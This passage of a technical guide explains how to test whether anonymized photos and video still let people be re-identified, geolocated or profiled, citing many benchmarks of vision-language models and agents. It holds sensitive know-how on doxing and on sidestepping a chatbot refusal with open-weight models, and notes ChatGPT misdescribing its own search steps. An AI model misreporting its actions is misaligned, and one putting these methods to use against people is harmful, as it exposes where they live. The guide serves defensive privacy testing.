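| Whole-person Gaussian blur | 50% | 40% | −5.4 | −5.2 |
| Whole-person blackout | 7.6% | 17.4% | −5.3 | −15.7 |
| Regeneration | 3.2% | 1.4% | −2.9 | −5.3 |

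Pixelating the whole person gave no protection in the standard test. The grid divided the frame into 30 by 30 squares, fine enough to keep the colours of a coat, trousers and bag roughly in place. A coarser grid might have protected people better.

Blackout removes colour and texture but leaves an outline, which can show someone's build, a skirt or a ponytail. Over several frames, the outline also shows how they walk. CCVID's footage came from a gait-recognition dataset, and many gait programs need only the outline. A plain rectangle would hide the person's shape but cover more of the scene. Blackout protected people less well when they had changed clothes, which is odd because a change of clothes should make matching harder. The percentages in the standard test fit about 158 queries rather than 500, so the two columns probably cover different sets of tracks.

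### What regeneration costs

On everyday video, regeneration lost about half as much accuracy as whole-person blur or blackout. On medical video it did no better than blur, even though the generator had received the captions that the questions came from, which contained the answers. The everyday questions are a fairer test because they came from a separate benchmark.

Some of the errors are more serious than one would expect from the averages. In one medical clip, a nurse was putting on a face mask while already wearing one, and in another the system left out a doctor's stethoscope. In a generated prison scene, the prisoners were Black men and the warden was a white man, although the prompt hadn't mentioned race. Software trained on a dataset with mistakes like these could learn things that never happened.

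Regeneration is also slow. A five-second clip takes two to three minutes on one data-centre graphics card, so an hour of video would take 24 to 36 hours.

Replacing the people in training videos can make the resulting software less accurate. In *StablePrivacy*, Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) trained software on videos in which people had been replaced, then tested it on real footage. Accuracy at recognizing actions fell only from 81.3% to 77.5%, but the software could often guess the action from the background, such as a golf course. With the backgrounds removed, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 58.0%. The score for outlining and tracking people fell from 44.2 to 34.8. The system is designed to keep some coarse structure from the original to make the videos more useful, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this can include the type and colour of clothing, which matching programs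 rely on.

### The same system on other footage

A rank-1 accuracy of 1.4% is close to guessing among 151 people, but accuracy was much higher in another test. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Video Anonymization*, tested the Stanford system on short clips from a different dataset, with at most 50 people in the gallery. They took clear pictures of each person from the start of a clip and searched for that person in the anonymized end of the clip. Three matching programs were right between 63.8% and 80.8% of the time, compared with 95% to 96% for unaltered video. The 80.8% came from a version of the program that the Stanford researchers had used in their own test.

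This was an easier search, because the person's clothes and surroundings were the same and only moments had passed. Chen and colleagues also have a competing system to promote. More worryingly, though, they found that 79.2% of a VLM's labels for people's gender, age group, hair and clothing colours were the same before and after regeneration, against 44.6% expected by chance. The captions may be partly responsible. When they tested their own system on museum footage, describing the person's real characteristics in the prompt raised one program's rank-1 accuracy from 16.4% to 24.4%.

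Their system instead chooses a different age group, build, skin tone and outfit for each clip, and specifies the other gender. On the clips where the Stanford system did badly, this reduced rank-1 accuracy to between 17.9% and 24.5%, but the new people followed the original poses much less closely. On the museum footage, the two systems were about equally private when tested with one of the three programs (12.2% and 12.6%).

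People can still be recognized by how they move after their appearance has been changed. A gait-recognition program matched 70.2% of people after the Stanford system had regenerated them, compared with 83.0% in the original clips. The system copies each pose exactly, which its developers list as a weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026), a privacy system for smart glasses, treats pose as sensitive information for the same reason.

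Joseph and Peleg (2025), in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics*, identified people from stick figures, using only the positions of 33 points on the body over 50 frames, a little more than three seconds. Their program reached 92.7% rank-1 accuracy on CCVID, the same benchmark on which a program that looks at appearance scored 1.4% after regeneration. Accuracy was 54.8% with single segments. Combining several segments of each video raised it to 88.1%, and re-sorting the matches raised it to the final 92.7%. Releasing shorter clips might therefore make identification harder.

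### Describing people in words

VLMs also make it possible to match people by descriptions such as "black backpack" or "short black hair". In *Following the Clues*, Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues (2025) had a VLM list each person's clothes, belongings and other visible features, then trained a program to match people from these lists alone. The program reached 31.8% rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501, whose test gallery contains 750 people. A program that used the pictures themselves reached 94.3%.

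On images from a different campus, with different cameras, the text-based program scored 12.4%, while the picture-based one fell to 9.9%. A description such as "backpack" still applies when the lighting changes. But when both programs were trained on the second campus and tested on Market-1501, the picture-based program scored 54.8% and the text-based one 25.9%.

The main benefit for a releaser is that people can read the descriptions. They can't tell from a vector why two pictures match, but a list might show that only one person in the dataset has a yellow guitar case. The releaser can then remove or recolour the case instead of blurring everyone.

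### How far the scores can be trusted

Rank-1 accuracy varies so much between tests that a single figure can't show that a tool is safe. FADM scored 96.2% in the Stanford researchers' standard test, 67.8% on Market-1501, and 41.6% on a dataset with more than 10,000 people. Aufschläger and colleagues, in their 2026 study of whole-body replacement, measured 33.4% for it on another dataset. Even when two teams masked out the people in Market-1501 and used the same matching program, one measured 45.5% and the other 12.7%.

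As with faces, accuracy generally falls as the gallery grows. If each of $k$ strangers independently has a probability $q$ of looking more similar than the right person, the right person comes first with probability

$$(1-q)^k$$

With $q=0.001$, that is 86% for 150 strangers but only 14% for 2,000. People aren't equally easy to confuse, since someone in a dark suit has far more lookalikes than someone in a wedding dress. An attacker can often shrink the gallery, for example by searching only the cameras near one station on one afternoon.

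Accuracy also depends on the time between images. On unaltered museum footage, a matching program was right 100% of the time when the gallery included the same moments as the queries. Chen and colleagues measured only 29.4% accuracy when the images came from different parts of the same clip. Some reported accuracy therefore comes from matching nearly identical frames rather than recognizing a person later.

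CCVID footage is also unusually easy to match. *Attention-based Shape and Gait Representations Learning for Video-based Cloth-Changing Person Re-Identification* (2024) describes its frontal views, clearly visible faces and lack of obstructions as simplistic. A crowded street would make matching harder. But nearly all these tests used existing matching programs without retraining them to recognize people after a particular treatment. Retraining worked against blurred faces, and an attacker could try it here too.

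### Testing repeated appearances

The most useful test checks whether software can link multiple appearances of the same person in the dataset. The releaser can use the original footage to determine the correct matches.

1. List everyone who appears in more than one clip, and note which appearances share a day, a camera or an outfit.
2. Use one appearance as the query and put the others in the gallery, along with as many other people as possible. Keep frames from the same clip out of the gallery.
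3. Search with anonymized queries in an anonymized gallery, to see whether a stranger could follow someone through the release. Then search with original pictures, to simulate an attacker who already has a clear photo of the person.
4. Run at least one program that uses appearance and, for video, one that uses gait or body joints. If possible, retrain one on other people who have had the same treatment.
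5. Repeat the searches with every person covered by a solid rectangle.

The last step shows how much of the accuracy comes from the surroundings. If the program still links the clips when it can't see the people, changing their bodies won't fix the problem. The releaser should mark the people's positions using the original footage, because an automatic detector may miss an altered person. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a detector found only 8.1% of blacked-out people in one dataset, and every person it missed counted as a failed match. This can make a treatment look more private than it is, because an attacker can draw a box around the black shape by hand.

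The releaser should report results for changed outfits and different days separately, because one average could hide that everyone is easy to follow within a day. They should also check which people the software matched, because a dataset with a low average can still expose its only wheelchair user in every clip. A VLM's descriptions can help find such people before the test by showing whose description fits nobody else. Someone who knows the participants should also check the clips, because Aufschläger and colleagues warn that acquaintances may still recognize a person's build and pose after anonymization has changed the whole body.

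A treatment fails if the software links people clearly more often than it does with the rectangles. This is true even if the dataset contains no names, because once an attacker can link someone's appearances, a single missed face or readable name badge identifies that person in all of them. Better anonymization may fix this, but publishing only one clip of each person is often simpler. If the dataset needs several clips per person, giving the person a different synthetic appearance in each one removes the easiest link but doesn't hide their gait.

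## Checking whether the background reveals the location

Covering every person with a rectangle leaves the background visible. In the photo of the woman in the green coat, the pharmacy sign, the tram stop and the short shadows can still be seen. Anyone who identifies the pharmacy narrows the anonymity set from all the women in a country to those who walk past one shop. Sometimes the location itself needs to stay secret, as with a shelter or a witness's home.

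### From map cells to clues

One long-standing approach treats geolocation as a multiple-choice question. It divides the map into cells and trains a program, on photos with known coordinates, to choose the right cell. In the simplest version, a guess in the neighbouring cell counts as just as wrong as a guess on another continent. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, gave their program partial credit for near misses instead. During training, each cell $i$ gets the target value

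$$y_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i-d_{\text{true}}}{75}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance in kilometres from the photo's real location to the centre of cell $i$, and $d_{\text{true}}$ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. The correct cell scores 1. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away scores 0.37, and one 300 km farther away scores 0.02. On 5,000 Street View locations, this change lowered the median error from 148 km to 131 km.

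A cell gives only a rough position, so PIGEON then searches the most likely cells for the training photos that most resemble the new one and bases its answer on their locations. Adding this step raised the share of guesses within a kilometre of the true location from 1.3% to 4.8%.

Some programs rely entirely on this kind of retrieval. It works like person matching, except that the gallery holds photos with known coordinates and the program copies the location of the closest match. The answer can be very precise if the gallery includes a photo of the same spot, but otherwise it can be thousands of kilometres off.

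Retrieval locates a photo by finding its closest match in a gallery of photos with known locations. In tests, the same photographer had often taken both. Jiang and colleagues looked at 568 Flickr photos for which this was true, and retrieval placed 78.2% of them within a kilometre of the correct location. When the researchers used the closest match by anyone else, the figure fell to 5.3%.

A VLM can locate a photo without a gallery by combining visual clues with general knowledge about the world. In *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), three people read the written reasoning of several models and judged that 98% of the answers came from clues. These included architecture, vegetation, licence-plate designs, the text on road signs and rubbish bins. Making a model reason step by step tends to help. In *Mission* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), this method placed 28.7% of photos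 within a kilometre of their true location, although the paper still calls the models' accuracy low in absolute terms.

An example from Anthropic shows how this reasoning can go wrong. A photo showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stags Head. Claude Mythos 5 combined the name with other clues and answered Cape Town. Two weaker models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, were misled by a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 wavered before answering Melbourne. Anthropic thinks the stronger models did better mainly because they have better vision and more knowledge of the world. A common name on a sign may therefore stop protecting a photo from cheap models within a year.

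### Adding search and zoom

*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for geolocation, a system in which a model chooses its own next steps and can use tools. The agent first scores how easy the photo looks to locate, starting at 50 points, adding 30 for a landmark and up to 20 for readable text, and subtracting 10 for an indoor scene. Depending on the score, it may ask a VLM directly, crop the photo to the useful clues, search the web for similar images, or reuse advice it saved from similar photos. It then combines the evidence into one answer. If that answer lacks a country, region or city, or the explanation looks weak, the agent tries another method.

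Zhang and colleagues tested the agent and OpenAI's o3 alone on the same 1,000 Flickr photos. On photos the system rated difficult, the agent named the right country 40.1% of the time, compared with 35.5% for o3 alone, and the right city 11.7% of the time, compared with 9.7%. On moderately hard photos, the agent did slightly worse than o3 alone (57.7% against 60.1% for the country). Web searches had turned up similar-looking places elsewhere.

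The agent also answered "unknown" much less often. For difficult photos, the share of these answers fell from 45.8% to 22.6%. Correct answers rose by fewer than five points, so most of the extra answers must have been wrong. By subtraction, the share of difficult photos placed in the wrong country rose from about 19% to about 37%. An attacker who can check the answers loses little from these errors, but a model that answers "unknown" instead of guessing is much safer for people who live at a wrongly guessed address.

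### Measuring how far off a guess is

Every measure of geolocation accuracy starts from the distance between the guess and the true location. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) points out that the mean of these distances is a poor summary because a few guesses on the wrong continent dominate it. The median error doesn't depend on how far off the worst guesses are.

Success within a distance is the share of guesses that fall within a chosen radius of the true location. Researchers usually report five radii, which roughly correspond to street (1 km), city (25 km), region (200 km), country (750 km) and continent (2,500 km). For most releases, the 1 km result matters far more than the others, because a circle with that radius covers only about three square kilometres, compared with almost 2,000 for a 25 km radius.

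Some tests instead use GeoGuessr's scoring system. Haas and colleagues worked out its formula, and researchers now commonly write it as

$$\text{score}=5000\cdot\exp(-d/1492.7)$$

with $d$ in kilometres. The score halves for every 1,034 km of error, according to *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), so it hardly changes at short distances:

| Error | Score |
|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 50 km | 4,835 |
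| 500 km | 3,577 |
| 5,000 km | 175 |

An attacker whose guess is off by 500 m can walk the remaining streets in an afternoon. If the guess is off by 5 km, the area to search is a hundred times larger, but the score differs by only 15 points out of 5,000. Postma and Ramalho, the Bellingcat investigators, therefore added a logarithmic score, in which reducing the error from 5 km to 500 m earns as many points as reducing it from 500 km to 50 km.

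The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test by fact-checkers at the Chinese news site The Paper, used ten photos from colleagues' phones, each from a different country. The free version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-6 with web search, placed six of them within a kilometre and had a median error of 0.39 km. Yet it ranked below GeoSeer and Doubao on the GeoGuessr-style score, because they made fewer very large errors, though they were less precise on most photos. ChatGPT is the greater worry for somebody hiding from a stalker, since it was usually more precise. The test was tiny and The Paper ran it only once, as its fact-checkers acknowledge, so it is weak evidence of which product is best.

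### Two meanings of "superhuman"

Anthropic ran its test without tools on 6,000 Flickr photos spread across the continents, leaving out those that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
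| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 locates photos to within a kilometre about 1.7 times as often. Opus 5's median error is nearly five times Mythos Preview's, but it locates photos that precisely only about a quarter less often. The gap between the best model and one that anybody can download is much smaller when measured by the share of photos located to within a kilometre than by median error.

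Anthropic bases its claim of near-superhuman skill on a comparison with the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players, whose median error was 151 km. That figure comes from 458 matches that Haas and colleagues ran between PIGEON and human players, and Anthropic calls it a proxy.

The players could look around in their Street View scenes, which can help a lot. Giving PIGEON four views of a place instead of one cut its median error from 131 km to 61 km. This makes the models' results more impressive, since they came from a single still picture. However, GeoGuessr makes each round of a match harder than the last, which raised PIGEON's error above its error on randomly chosen places and presumably raised the players' errors too. Street View cars also record dull stretches of road that people would rarely photograph. Nobody has shown the net effect of these differences.

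Bellingcat tested models on 52 unpublished photos that were harder than those in its earlier rounds, and each model had to give a single set of coordinates. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best.

Postma and Ramalho's results mostly agree with Anthropic's, although they concluded that geolocation still needs a human, which seems to contradict Anthropic's conclusion. Several models placed 10 of the 52 photos (19%) within a kilometre of their true locations. That is close to Anthropic's 18% to 24% for its better models, although with so few photos the true rate could be from about 11% to 32%. The best models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km, so their median error was far below the GeoGuessr champions' 151 km.

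The "superhuman" claim is probably fair if it means quickly naming the right area for a photo from anywhere in the world. Even Postma and Ramalho found that the models could narrow down a location faster than a person under some conditions. Georgia Tech researchers were a little more cautious. They found that models were almost as good as the world's best players but weak at explaining their reasoning.

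The claim fails if the word means finding the exact spot and being able to prove it, as a Bellingcat investigator does. Investigators have hours, maps, satellite pictures and colleagues who check their work, and neither test measured a person working that way on the same photos. A newsroom verifying a video needs this second kind of skill. The first kind matters more to somebody deciding whether to release a photo, because an attacker who is wrong about four photos can still do harm with the fifth.

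### Photos of people and their homes

Flickr photos and street scenes aren't much like the selfies and snapshots that people post from home. Luo and colleagues wanted to test those, and made their own. Their collection, DoxBench, has 500 iPhone photos from six areas of California, with the researchers themselves posing in more than 100 staged scenes. Three privacy levels cover most of the set:

- Level 1: a recognizable person somewhere other than a home
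- Level 2: a home or its immediate surroundings, such as a fenced yard, with no recognizable person
- Level 3: a recognizable person at a home

Luo and colleagues counted a guess as a success if it fell within 564 m (1,850 feet) of the true location, the radius California's privacy law uses to define precise geolocation. A circle that size covers one square kilometre, which can contain 20,000 people in a dense city or one house in farming country.

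For comparison, they recruited 268 people online who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of geolocation.

| | Gave a usable address | Within 564 m | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 99.1% | 6.0% | 37.2 km |
| GPT-5, one guess | 78.4% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| GPT-5, three guesses | 74.2% | 22.0% | 2.2 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one guess | 84.5% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
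| GPT-4o, one guess | 13.0% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |

GPT-5 was right for 22.03% of the photos when allowed three guesses, the best result in the test. The single-guess figure of 17.4% is fairer to compare with the non-experts' result, and is still nearly three times as high. The non-experts were ordinary people with a search engine, so the result suggests that a chatbot greatly helps a stranger with no particular skill.

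The medians in the last row make GPT-4o appear ten times as precise as GPT-5 only because it answered about one photo in eight, presumably the easy ones. Its success rate over all the photos was the same as the non-experts'. The medians also leave out extreme errors, so they look better than they would if every answer were included.

Luo and colleagues also convert the results into bits, the unit used earlier for picking one person out of a crowd. If a model answers a share $v$ of the photos, its score is roughly

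$$v\cdot\log_2\frac{A}{\pi\, d_{50}\,\bar d}$$

where $A$ is the Earth's land area, $d_{50}$ is the median error and $\bar d$ is the mean error. A small extra term accounts for the choice to answer at all. The published scores are 100 times larger, to make them easier to compare. On the original scale, GPT-5 gets 16.3 bits with one guess and the non-experts get 13.1. Those numbers flatter everybody, because about 8.5 bits are enough to place a photo in California, where all of the photos came from.

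Locations were harder to find at the more sensitive levels. With one guess, the average success rate fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2 and by another 2.8 points from level 2 to level 3. This is somewhat reassuring, because a photo taken at home reveals more than one taken in a café. But photos taken at home still aren't safe, because a correct guess reveals where somebody lives.

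Reflections were the hardest clues to use. In 46 photos where most of the evidence about the location was reflected in a window, car body or other shiny surface, the average success rate was 3.5% with one guess and 5.8% with three. In one of the exceptions, o3 recognized the towers of Century City in Los Angeles from their curved reflection in a self-driving car's sensor. A reflected street can help reveal the location, but readable text elsewhere in the photo is worth checking first.

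To see what tools add, the researchers took 30 photos on which o3 had failed badly and retried them in the web version of ChatGPT, where o3 could zoom in and search. The median error fell from 64 km to 27 km, and the number of photos placed in the right neighbourhood rose from one to nine. Part of the improvement may have been luck, since a model's worst answers should be expected to improve somewhat on a second try, with or without tools.

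A second comparison avoids that problem. It used 50 Street View images of people near homes across the United States, with every face blurred. o3 placed 16% of the images (eight) within 564 m of the true location without tools and 34% (17) with them, and the median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km. These counts are small, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but anyone who tests images before release using only a model without search is probably underestimating the risk.

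DoxBench excludes private rooms for legal and ethical reasons, so its results don't cover indoor photos. Some tools, such as the police software Raven, have large galleries of interiors. The models tested also date from 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them.

### Why the kind of photo matters so much

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. Results varied as much between sets as between good and bad models. GPT-4.1 was the best model overall, and Qwen-2.5-72B was the best open-weight model on the first set.

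| Images | Success means | GPT-4.1 | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling social media posts | within 1 km | 61% | 36% |
| Flickr, small set | within 1 km | 23.2% | 10.1% |
| Flickr, large set | within 1 km | 19.1% | 6.9% |
| Street views from around the world | within 100 km | 11.6% | 2.0% |

The last row uses a radius a hundred times larger, but its scores are still lower. About 85% of the images in the first set contain text, such as shop names and signs, which probably explains much of the gap. The street views come from 225 countries and territories, and many show little more than a road and some trees.

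Grainge and colleagues treat the 61% as a warning about social media. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, published in 2026 with some of the same universities, adds that most people don't know that common AI tools can locate their photos. The warning is sound, but the 61% doesn't apply to social media in general. DoxBench's photos also imitate social media posts, and the same model, GPT-4.1, placed only 13.8% of them within 564 m with one guess. The smaller radius accounts for some of the difference, and the rest probably comes from the pictures, since a suburban front yard has fewer signs than a city street.

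Street views remain difficult for newer models too. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini-3.8-Flash named the right country for 66.4% of the street views they tested and placed 24.3% of one set of Flickr photos within a kilometre of their true location. This difficulty helps protect a single random frame of driving footage. But a drive produces thousands of frames, and once one of them shows a readable street name, the frames before and after it are no longer hard to place.

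People are also poor judges of which photos are risky. Before testing the six tools, The Paper's fact-checkers ranked the ten photos by how hard they would be to locate. They rated a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles easiest, because it had a landmark and a readable bus-stop sign. It came only seventh in the tools' combined results, mostly because Gemini placed it in Japan. Every tool placed a photo from Spain within a kilometre of its true location, although the fact-checkers had ranked it in the middle. A releaser who tests only the photos that look risky will therefore miss some that AI can locate.

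### Building a fair location test

Testers should decide what counts as a failure before running a location test. If the dataset's description already says that the footage comes from central Hamburg, a guess of "Hamburg" reveals nothing new, and the test should count only guesses that identify a particular street or building. For a photo of a shelter, even a guess that gets only the district right may reveal too much. The 1 km threshold is a reasonable default in a city, but in the countryside a guess within 25 km can be enough for somebody who knows the area to find the place.

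The sample should be random within each kind of image: indoor and outdoor, with and without text, at home and in public. An overall average would hide which kind most often reveals its location. Photos from the same place or the same drive aren't independent, so they should count as one result. Jiang and colleagues found that the 2,997 photos in one benchmark came from only 198 photographers, which makes its results much less certain than the number of photos suggests.

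As in the face test, the tester should process each file the same way as the images being released. The tester should also rename each file, because a model could get the location from a name like "IMG_Lisbon_04" rather than from the picture.

It is worth running at least three versions of the attack:

- a leading VLM with no tools
- a leading VLM that can search the web and zoom in
- an open-weight model

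The third option also covers an attacker whose commercial chatbot refuses to help. It may be the only safe choice for images too sensitive to upload to a company's servers, since the releaser can run it on their own computer. The tester should allow several guesses per photo, repeat each run, and keep the closest answer, because an attacker can do the same. The tester should record answers such as "unknown" in a separate column and include them in the total, but not treat them as evidence that the photo is safe.

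Geolocation test results go out of date quickly. In June 2025, ChatGPT's o4-mini-high ranked first in a Bellingcat comparison of 500 tests, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google's AI Mode had overtaken it by August, and other models lead now. A test from last year therefore has to be run again before new images are released.

#### Ruling out memory

A model may locate a published photo by recalling its caption from training rather than by using clues in the scene, so tests on old published photos can overstate the risk to new ones. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined this problem in a large Flickr collection whose captions can include coordinates. Removing photos that the models might have memorized barely changed the results, which suggests that exact recall was not the main explanation for that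 collection. This may not be true of other images or newer models.

The best remedy is to use photos that have never been online. Someone preparing to release images usually has plenty, since those images are still unpublished. Bellingcat used such photos. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, did too, testing nine models on photos that appear in no public dataset. Anthropic repeated its Flickr test with photos newer than its models' training data and got similar results.

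Zhang and colleagues used DoxBench to check for memorization because its photos were only months old. Those photos are now on a public website, so later models may have trained on them. For their main test, on older Flickr photos, they argue that memorization would help o3 and their agent equally. That is a good reason to trust the comparison between the two, but it doesn't show that either would do as well on a new photo.

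If the images have already been online, the tester can check whether a model has memorized their locations by giving it only the file name, caption or dataset name. Anthropic ran a similar check when it tested whether models could work out where Twitter users lived from their posts. It gave the models 185 users' pseudonyms without any posts. The median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, larger than the 677 km from answering "New York City" every time, so the models had evidently not memorized the users' locations.

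That fixed answer is a useful baseline, because only successes beyond it show that the background reveals the location. If most of a dataset comes from one city, a program that always names the city centre will usually be within 25 km of the right place without looking at the images. In the Twitter test, at least one model reliably placed 135 users within a kilometre of home, but Anthropic judged 23 of those to be mostly luck, because the model had named the middle of a city and the user happened to live nearby.

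#### Photos the attacker may already have

Jiang and colleagues recommend removing a photographer's other pictures from a benchmark's gallery so that the test measures whether software recognizes the place, but an attacker will leave them in. If the photographer has a public account, the releaser should run a retrieval test with those pictures in the gallery and again without them. If only the run with those pictures succeeds, the danger comes from the account, and blurring a street sign won't help. Publishing without the photographer's name may help a little, but the program can match the pictures without knowing any names.

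#### Finding the clue responsible

For each photo that a model locates, the releaser needs to know which details revealed the location. The model's explanation is only a starting point. In the test by The Paper, ChatGPT's account of its search suggested that it had matched three-dimensional terrain in Google Earth, but it wrote afterward that it had never done so.

A better check is to cover the suspected clue and ask the model again. Luo and colleagues did this with a photo that o3 had traced to a particular church in Suzhou. With the church's steel cross covered, the model could name only the city, from the water and the skyline. In other photos, covering one clue changed nothing because the remaining clues were enough to identify the location. The tester should therefore keep covering clues until the model's guess falls outside the chosen distance. A person should then spend a fixed time,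 perhaps half an hour, trying to find the building from the model's best remaining guesses. If that person finds it, the photo fails, even if no model could have found the building alone.

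## Checking whether separate clues add up to a name

The street where someone took a photo usually isn't enough to identify the person in it. But the same photo often reveals other clues, such as the person's sex, rough age and job, and each one shrinks the group of people it could be. Anyone releasing the photo therefore has to test the clues together, even after testing the face, body and background separately.

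### How quickly the anonymity set shrinks

An attacker might locate a photo of someone at home, with the face blacked out, to within 1 km in a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre. A circle with that radius covers 3.14 square kilometres, so about 15,700 people live in it. The photo might also reveal the person's sex, a ten-year age band that covers one resident in eight, and an occupation that one resident in 200 has.

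| Clue | Share who fit | People left, 1 km radius | People left, 100 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | – | 15,700 | 157 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 7,850 | 79 |
| Age band | 1 in 8 | 980 | 10 |
| Occupation | 1 in 200 | 5 | 0.05 |

An attacker can look up five people one at a time. The 0.05 means that only about one in twenty circles with a 100 m radius would contain someone of the right sex, age and occupation by chance. Since the photo shows that one such person lives there, that person is almost certainly the only one. Without the occupation, the smaller circle still leaves only ten people.

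The occupation contributes 7.6 bits of information, nearly twice as much as sex (1 bit) and the age band (3 bits) combined. A uniform or lanyard therefore deserves more attention than a visible hand that suggests someone's age.

A few clues can narrow down a real population just as quickly. Tsaprazlis and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postal code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of people in the United States. Photos rarely show a birth date, but a photo of a birthday cake with "40" on it reveals the exact date if it is posted that day.

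### Correlated clues and visitors

Multiplying the shares is only right if the clues are independent, which they seldom are. The correct calculation uses the share of people *still left* who fit each new clue:

$$n = N\cdot P(a)\cdot P(b\mid a)\cdot P(c\mid a,b)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in the circle, and $P(b\mid a)$ is the share of those with clue $a$ who also have clue $b$. Suppose women make up 90% of the occupation in the example. If the photo shows a woman, about nine people remain, because knowing her sex barely narrows the group with that job. If it shows a man, only about one remains. The simple calculation gives five in both cases, so it overstates the risk to the woman and badly understates the risk to the man.

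People with the same job also cluster in certain areas. Near a large hospital, one resident in 20 might have the occupation rather than one in 200, which would leave about 50 possible matches.

The example used a photo taken at home because the count of residents is only meaningful there. Somebody photographed in a shopping street may live across the city. If the street draws people from a city of a million, about 310 people match the same sex, age and occupation. A useful estimate of the number of candidates is between 5 and 310, because people who live nearby are more likely to be in the picture and an attacker would start with them.

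### How well models infer the clues

An attacker also has to get each clue right. Tömekçe and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how well VLMs infer personal attributes from photos that mostly don't show the person. They collected pictures from Reddit, many of them of rooms and belongings, and labelled each one with whatever they could reliably infer about the person who posted it. While labelling, they could search the web but couldn't look at the rest of the account. Afterwards they read the person's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. That left 554 labels, about 90% of them from images that showed no part of a person.

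| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| Where the person lives | 77 | 87.0% | 70.1% |
| Where the photo was taken | 92 | 79.3% | 63.0% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | 52.8% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | 71.0% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | 67.1% |
| Has a partner | 26 | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | 50.0% |

GPT-4V was right 77.6% of the time overall. It processed the whole set in five minutes for $12, while labelling by hand had taken about 40 hours, worth roughly $1,400. Scoring in the location rows was lenient because naming the right country was enough. Accuracy for where people live fell from 87.0% to 58.4% when the label gave a city or state and the model had to match it.

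Occupations were labeled only where a person could work them out, so the 77.4% accuracy for occupation isn't the chance that a photo reveals someone's job. Only 31 of the 554 labels are occupations, so the strongest clue in the calculation above is one that photos seldom provide. With so few labels, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 89%.

These accuracies show how errors pile up. If mistakes about sex, age and occupation are independent, all three are right

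$$0.945\times 0.744\times 0.774\approx 54\%$$

of the time. In nearly half of cases, then, the attacker's five candidates wouldn't include the person in the photo. If the attacker also has to place the photo within a kilometre, which the best model in Anthropic's test did for 23.7% of photos, the figure drops to about 13%.

Widening the age band to twenty years roughly doubles the set to ten people but makes it more likely to include the right person. If the set leaves that person out, it still consists of real people who live in the neighbourhood, and one of them may get a visit meant for somebody else.

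### Several photos of one person

A single photo may not show a person's job or home, but their other photos often do. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* tested this with 251 volunteers from 31 occupations. Each supplied ten photos and the true answers for twelve attributes, including age, region, income, health and personality type. Its system, HolmesEye, uses a VLM to describe each photo and then compare the photos in groups of three. A language model combines the descriptions into a profile, prompts the VLM to check the photos for missing details, and gives a final answer.

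With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HolmesEye scored 90.5%, compared with 79.7% when the same model received all ten photos and one carefully written prompt. Fifty educated people with access to search engines scored 75.5% and took about eleven and a half minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took less than three and a half.

The scores overstate the danger posed by an ordinary photo album. The researchers asked volunteers to choose photos that subtly reflected their attributes, and some volunteers substituted similar public pictures for their own. Many answers could earn partial credit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best-performing model, judged how close each answer was for age, region, occupation and personality type, so it was partly grading its own work. The models also tended to place people in higher social and economic groups than their own, which would lead an attacker to search the wrong neighborhoods.

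The effect of adding photos is more useful to someone deciding what to release. In a test with 50 of the volunteers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the HolmesEye system scored 62.2% from five photos, 72.5% from seven and 79.7% from ten. An eleventh photo raised the score by only 0.4 points. The score would probably rise more slowly with a random album, because every photo in this collection contained hints. Even so, releasing five photos of a person is clearly safer than releasing ten.

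Places and times can also combine to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of people in mobile-phone datasets. An attacker who holds phone records could therefore identify someone from four dated photos taken in four recognizable places, even if the photos show nothing else about the person.

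An attacker who combines photos first has to know that they show the same person. A shared account can establish this, but otherwise the attacker needs person matching or some other link, and VLMs can help with that too. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) invented 40 people and gave each ten images and a written record, covering details such as addresses, health and travel. It tested whether VLMs could decide which images and records belonged together and follow chains of clues between them.

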